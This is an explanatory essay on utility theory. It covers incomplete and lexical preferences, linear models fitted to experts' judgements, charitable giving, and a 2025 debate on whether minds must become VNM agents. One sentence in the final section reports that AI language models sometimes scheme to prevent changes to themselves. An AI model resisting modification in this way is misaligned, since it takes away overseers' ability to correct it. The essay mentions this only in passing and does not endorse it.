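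Philosophers use a small-improvement test to check whether two options are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice between a career in the military and a career as a priest. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher military salary would make the military career better, so if the higher salary doesn't settle the choice, they weren't equally good. The choice between *X* and *Y* also stays open after a small improvement, because raising *X*'s first score from 8 to 8.1 only lowers the weight at which the two tie from 0.444 to 0.440.

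Someone with an exact but unknown weight would hesitate just as much after the pay rise, so the test doesn't show that the agent has no exact weight. Some philosophers think there is always a fact about which career is better, even if nobody can discover it. Others think "better" is vague in such cases, or that the careers can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang holds that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

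An agent with no exact weight violates the completeness axiom, but much of the VNM theory still applies. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that such an agent has at least one utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever option it prefers. The function may also rank options the agent has no preference between. For example, a function with a weight of 0.5 ranks *Y* above *Z*, as the agent does, but it also ranks *X* above *Y*, by 5 to 4.5. An agent that followed this function would never act against its preferences, but it would be adding a preference for *X* over *Y*.

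*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that a set of VNM utility functions can represent an agent's preferences if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the set of possible outcomes meets a technical condition. The agent then finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the preferences also satisfy Pareto indifference, Harsanyi's theorem applies to each function separately, so each is a weighted sum of the individual values' utilities, and the set of functions gives a set of possible weightings.

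Even without completeness, the theory rules out the parent's strict preference for a coin toss over either outright gift. Each utility function in the set scores the toss as an average of the two gifts, so none can rank it above both. But the student torn between medicine and music may toss a coin if she has no exact weight, because doing so doesn't go against any of her preferences.

If an agent has no weight and forgets its earlier choices, it may swap *X* for *Y*, and later swap *Y* for an option that scores (7.9, 2), which is worse than *X*. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its choices then depend on the past, like those of the mother in Machina's example, who would not toss the coin again.

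### When one value always comes first

Some people think they need no weights because one value always takes priority. A commenter on Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* described a parent who wants above all to minimise the number of her children who die in her lifetime. We can give each outcome two numbers, one for this priority and one for everything else. The parent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Such priority is called lexical because dictionaries also order words by the first letter, then by the second.

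Lexical preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity. Suppose the parent would like to see a film. The best outcome is that her child lives and she sees it, the next is that her child lives and she stays at home, and the worst is that her child dies. By continuity, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as staying at home. But a gamble with any chance of death is worse than staying at home, and one with no chance of death is better, because she is certain to see the film.

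Under such a rule, the second number almost never affects the choice, because two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. If driving to the cinema raises her child's risk of death by one in a billion, the parent must stay at home, however good the film is. She must also give up her evening to anything that would lower the risk by one in a billion. Another commenter pointed out that the surest way to minimise the expected number of deaths is to have no children. The first commenter replied that the priority was meant to apply only once the parent had children.

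The parent could ignore any difference in risk below one in a million, but her preferences might then be circular. Suppose a trip to a nearby cinema adds a risk of 0.6 in a million, and a trip to a better cinema further away adds 1.2 in a million. She prefers the nearby cinema to staying at home, and the distant cinema to the nearby one, because she ignores the extra 0.6 in a million each time. But she prefers staying at home to going to the distant cinema, because a difference of 1.2 in a million is above her threshold.

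A very large weight may be closer to what people mean when they say their children come first. Suppose everything else the parent cares about is worth between 0 and 1, and each child's life has a weight of 1,000. A parent with these weights obeys all four axioms. She would never accept the certain death of a child in exchange for anything else, but she would go to see a film worth 0.001 if the trip raised the risk of a death by less than one in a million.

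The same discussion included a suggestion to keep strict priority by using surreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. One value can then have infinitely more weight than another, so a single function can represent the preference, but the parent still has to stay at home.

### Learning weights from past choices

We may be able to infer weights from an agent's past choices that we couldn't learn by asking. Psychologists have tried something similar with experts, finding the weighted sum that best fits an expert's past judgements and then using it to make new ones. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reviewed studies in which this formula usually did better than the expert it was fitted to.

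In one study, 29 clinical psychologists judged from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas fitted to their judgements agreed better with the patients' later diagnoses than 26 of the 29 psychologists did. In a study at the University of Illinois, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and every judge did worse than the formula fitted to that judge's predictions. The table gives the average correlations between predictions and results in five studies. The random weights all had the right sign, and the last column uses the weights that fit the results best.

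| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
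| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In all five studies, equal weights did better than the experts' own weights, and random weights did about as well as the experts'. This counts against the usual explanation, which was that the formula keeps an expert's principles and removes the effects of tiredness and distraction. The experts therefore contributed mainly by choosing the measures and knowing whether each one counted for or against, which fits an earlier remark by Dawes and a colleague that one has only to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

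Later research supports some of these findings more strongly than others. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a review of studies on health and behaviour, found that formal methods of combining data were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies. The review supports using formulas in general, including those fitted to results rather than to anyone's judgement.

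The evidence for formulas fitted to experts' judgments is weaker. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of 52 tasks. The formula beat the judges in 42 of them, but it raised the correlation by only 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Correcting a subset of the data for measurement error and similar problems gave a larger overall gain.

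In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) found strong evidence that weighting qualities consistently across candidates improves predictions. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples, on seven qualities and then overall. The overall ratings correlated with later job performance at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13, while the sum of the seven ratings correlated at 0.19, 0.33 and 0.22. Yu and Kuncel also drew random positive weights 10,000 times and applied each set to every candidate. The resulting scores predicted performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings in 77% of the draws for the first sample and in every draw for the other two. When they drew new weights for each candidate, the average correlation fell by about half.

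Equal weights do well only under certain conditions, so the parent may still need to worry about her weight on promises. A participant in a forum discussion of *The robust beauty of improper linear models* explained that experts tend to pick measures that are about equally important and closely correlated, so that a candidate who does well on one usually does well on the others. Dawes notes that even if two measures are uncorrelated, doubling the weight on one gives totals that correlate at 0.80 with those from doubling the weight on the other. But if the measures have a correlation of −0.8, the two sets of totals are uncorrelated.

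Hard choices between values are usually of the second kind. After an agent discards the options that are worse on every value, the remaining ones tend to be good on one value and bad on another, like *X* and *Y*. The choice among them then depends heavily on the weights.

Dawes describes a case in which equal weights helped people who disagreed about values. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. It was a Pareto improvement on the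 old bullet, so people could see that it was better without agreeing on weights. But eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, and someone with different weights might have preferred another of them.

### From a diagnosis to a person's values

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Vaniver used the research on experts to argue that people could benefit from a formula for their own values. On this view, people's preferences would fit together consistently, but are too hard to combine in the moment. If a simple formula based on a doctor can diagnose a disease better than the doctor, one based on a person might satisfy that person's values better than their own decisions do. Vaniver accepted that guiding a life would take much more data than diagnosing one disease, and probably a more sophisticated method.

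A later diagnosis shows whether the doctor or the formula was right, but nothing comparable shows what a person should want. A formula fitted to the parent's choices would remove her random errors but copy her habit of giving in when a child cries. It could serve her values worse than she does, since she sometimes resists the crying.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's results give little reassurance here. When accuracy was measured against somebody's judgement instead of an objective fact or a test score, the average gain was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25. There were only four such tasks, and they compared the judges' answers with someone else's opinion, not with the judges' own considered values.

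Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that the classic results concern problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that they assess decisions only on average. A hospital that makes thousands of diagnoses benefits from a method that is right slightly more often, but someone may choose a career only once, and the considerations that matter most may not be on any list.

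Consistency can help even without an outside standard. It would have helped the agent that made inconsistent trade-offs between its own welfare and its family's. But choosing a weight at random, which worked well enough for predicting grades, might have left that agent's family with nothing.

### Whether to switch

Nisan thought that people could improve some decisions just by knowing that consistent weights must exist, without knowing what they are. For example, Nisan recommended that small donors give everything to the best cause, with some caveats and exceptions, although many people feel that they should divide their donations among several.

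Suppose a donor has $100, and that giving it all to one charity achieves (8, 2) and to another (3, 6). A small donor's money hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so giving $50 to each achieves (5.5, 4). Dividing the money is as good as either undivided gift if *w* is exactly 4/9, and for any other *w* one of the undivided gifts is better. So a donor who is sure of having some exact weight has no reason to divide the money, even without knowing which charity to choose.

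Wei Dai agreed that this seemed a reasonable improvement but doubted that it had much to do with Nisan's theorem. The example supports this doubt. If the donor can choose only between these two charities, the divided gift is on the Pareto frontier, so the theorem does not rule it out. If a third charity could achieve (6, 5) with the same $100, dividing the money between the first two would be worse on both values, and the donor would have a reason to stop dividing it that didn't depend on having a weight.

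Wei Dai saw a choice between two imperfect methods. A utility function would be optimal in some respects, but in arguing for one, Nisan set aside the limits on what an agent can compute and assumed that it can commit itself to a plan. The decision-making abilities people have evolved are far from optimal, but they probably take some account of these problems. Wei Dai therefore preferred to keep them and look for local Pareto improvements. Nisan thought this was a reasonable default, except where we know how our ordinary way of deciding goes wrong. Nisan thought we do know this about charity, because the wish to divide donations comes partly from motives that donors wouldn't endorse and from rules of thumb that don't suit the problem.

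Vaniver thought someone unsure of their weights had only "a measurement problem". Another commenter doubted the measurements would be good enough to justify the effort. Even if this commenter could put a number on each value, the numbers would contain random noise, drift over time and be distorted by the conversion to a common unit.

Vaniver's description fits someone who has a weight and can't yet state it precisely, but not someone whose preferences don't settle the choice between *X* and *Y*. That person has no weight to measure until they decide. Wei Dai's approach suits both people, but it relies on noticing local improvements, and inconsistent trade-offs are hard to notice because each one looks reasonable on its own.

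### Other things a mind might become

Salamon's post led to a debate in 2025 about whether minds must come to resemble VNM agents as they become more capable. Salamon used "VNM agent" to mean an agent with a fixed utility function that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. People sometimes behave like this, and so do AI language models when they scheme to prevent changes to themselves. Salamon suggested that this might be only one of several simple patterns a mind can follow, each reinforcing itself for a time. People who believe in maximising expected utility get better at it, and the same might be true of people who believe in other patterns.

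Salamon tentatively offered an economy as an example of another pattern. An economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals gain and lose money, but it becomes more productive over time. It can also violate independence. Someone who cares a lot about a possible flood will spend money preparing for it, and if the flood never comes, will have less money left to influence what the economy produces. So adding a chance of a flood can change what the economy produces even when no flood happens. Salamon admitted to having no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but also had none of how a VNM agent keeps its own parts from taking over.

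One participant, habryka, thought money-pump arguments were still a good reason to be VNM-rational. On this view, the test of VNM-rationality is roughly whether someone could exploit you, and passing it doesn't require any particular way of thinking. A person who passes has some utility function but needn't know what it is or use it to decide.

Steven Byrnes replied that this reasoning is circular if the utility function covers only the distant future. Someone who also cares about how they act can agree that they are losing money and answer, "I still want to behave that way." If the function can also cover how they act, they may have a utility function, but then almost any behaviour fits some function. Writing a fair procedure into the outcome raised the same problem.

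Other participants accepted that money pumps put some pressure on a mind but thought other pressures might be stronger. A mind made of several parts may need to treat them fairly to hold together, and one that lives among others may gain friends by adopting their ethics. Salamon added that keeping firm control of one's goals can take a lot of resources. A company that hires brilliant young scientists may have to spend a lot to keep them from ever disrupting its plans.

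Another commenter compared living by a utility function to designing a vase. The designer cares about weight, strength, cost and perhaps fifty other things. To find the best design with a weighted sum, the designer must guess the weights before seeing any results. In practice, people don't know how much strength they would give up for lightness until they can compare several good vases, so designing is partly an experiment to find out what they want. Someone replied that the VNM axioms only restrict preferences and were never meant as a method for making decisions, just as nobody does their taxes from the axioms of arithmetic.

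An agent can use the vase designer's method and still have consistent weights later. If it compares *X* with *Y* and settles on *X*, it has reason to treat its weight from then on as at least 4/9, unless it comes to think the choice was a mistake. This narrows its range from 0.3–0.6 to 0.44–0.6, which it can use in its next decision.
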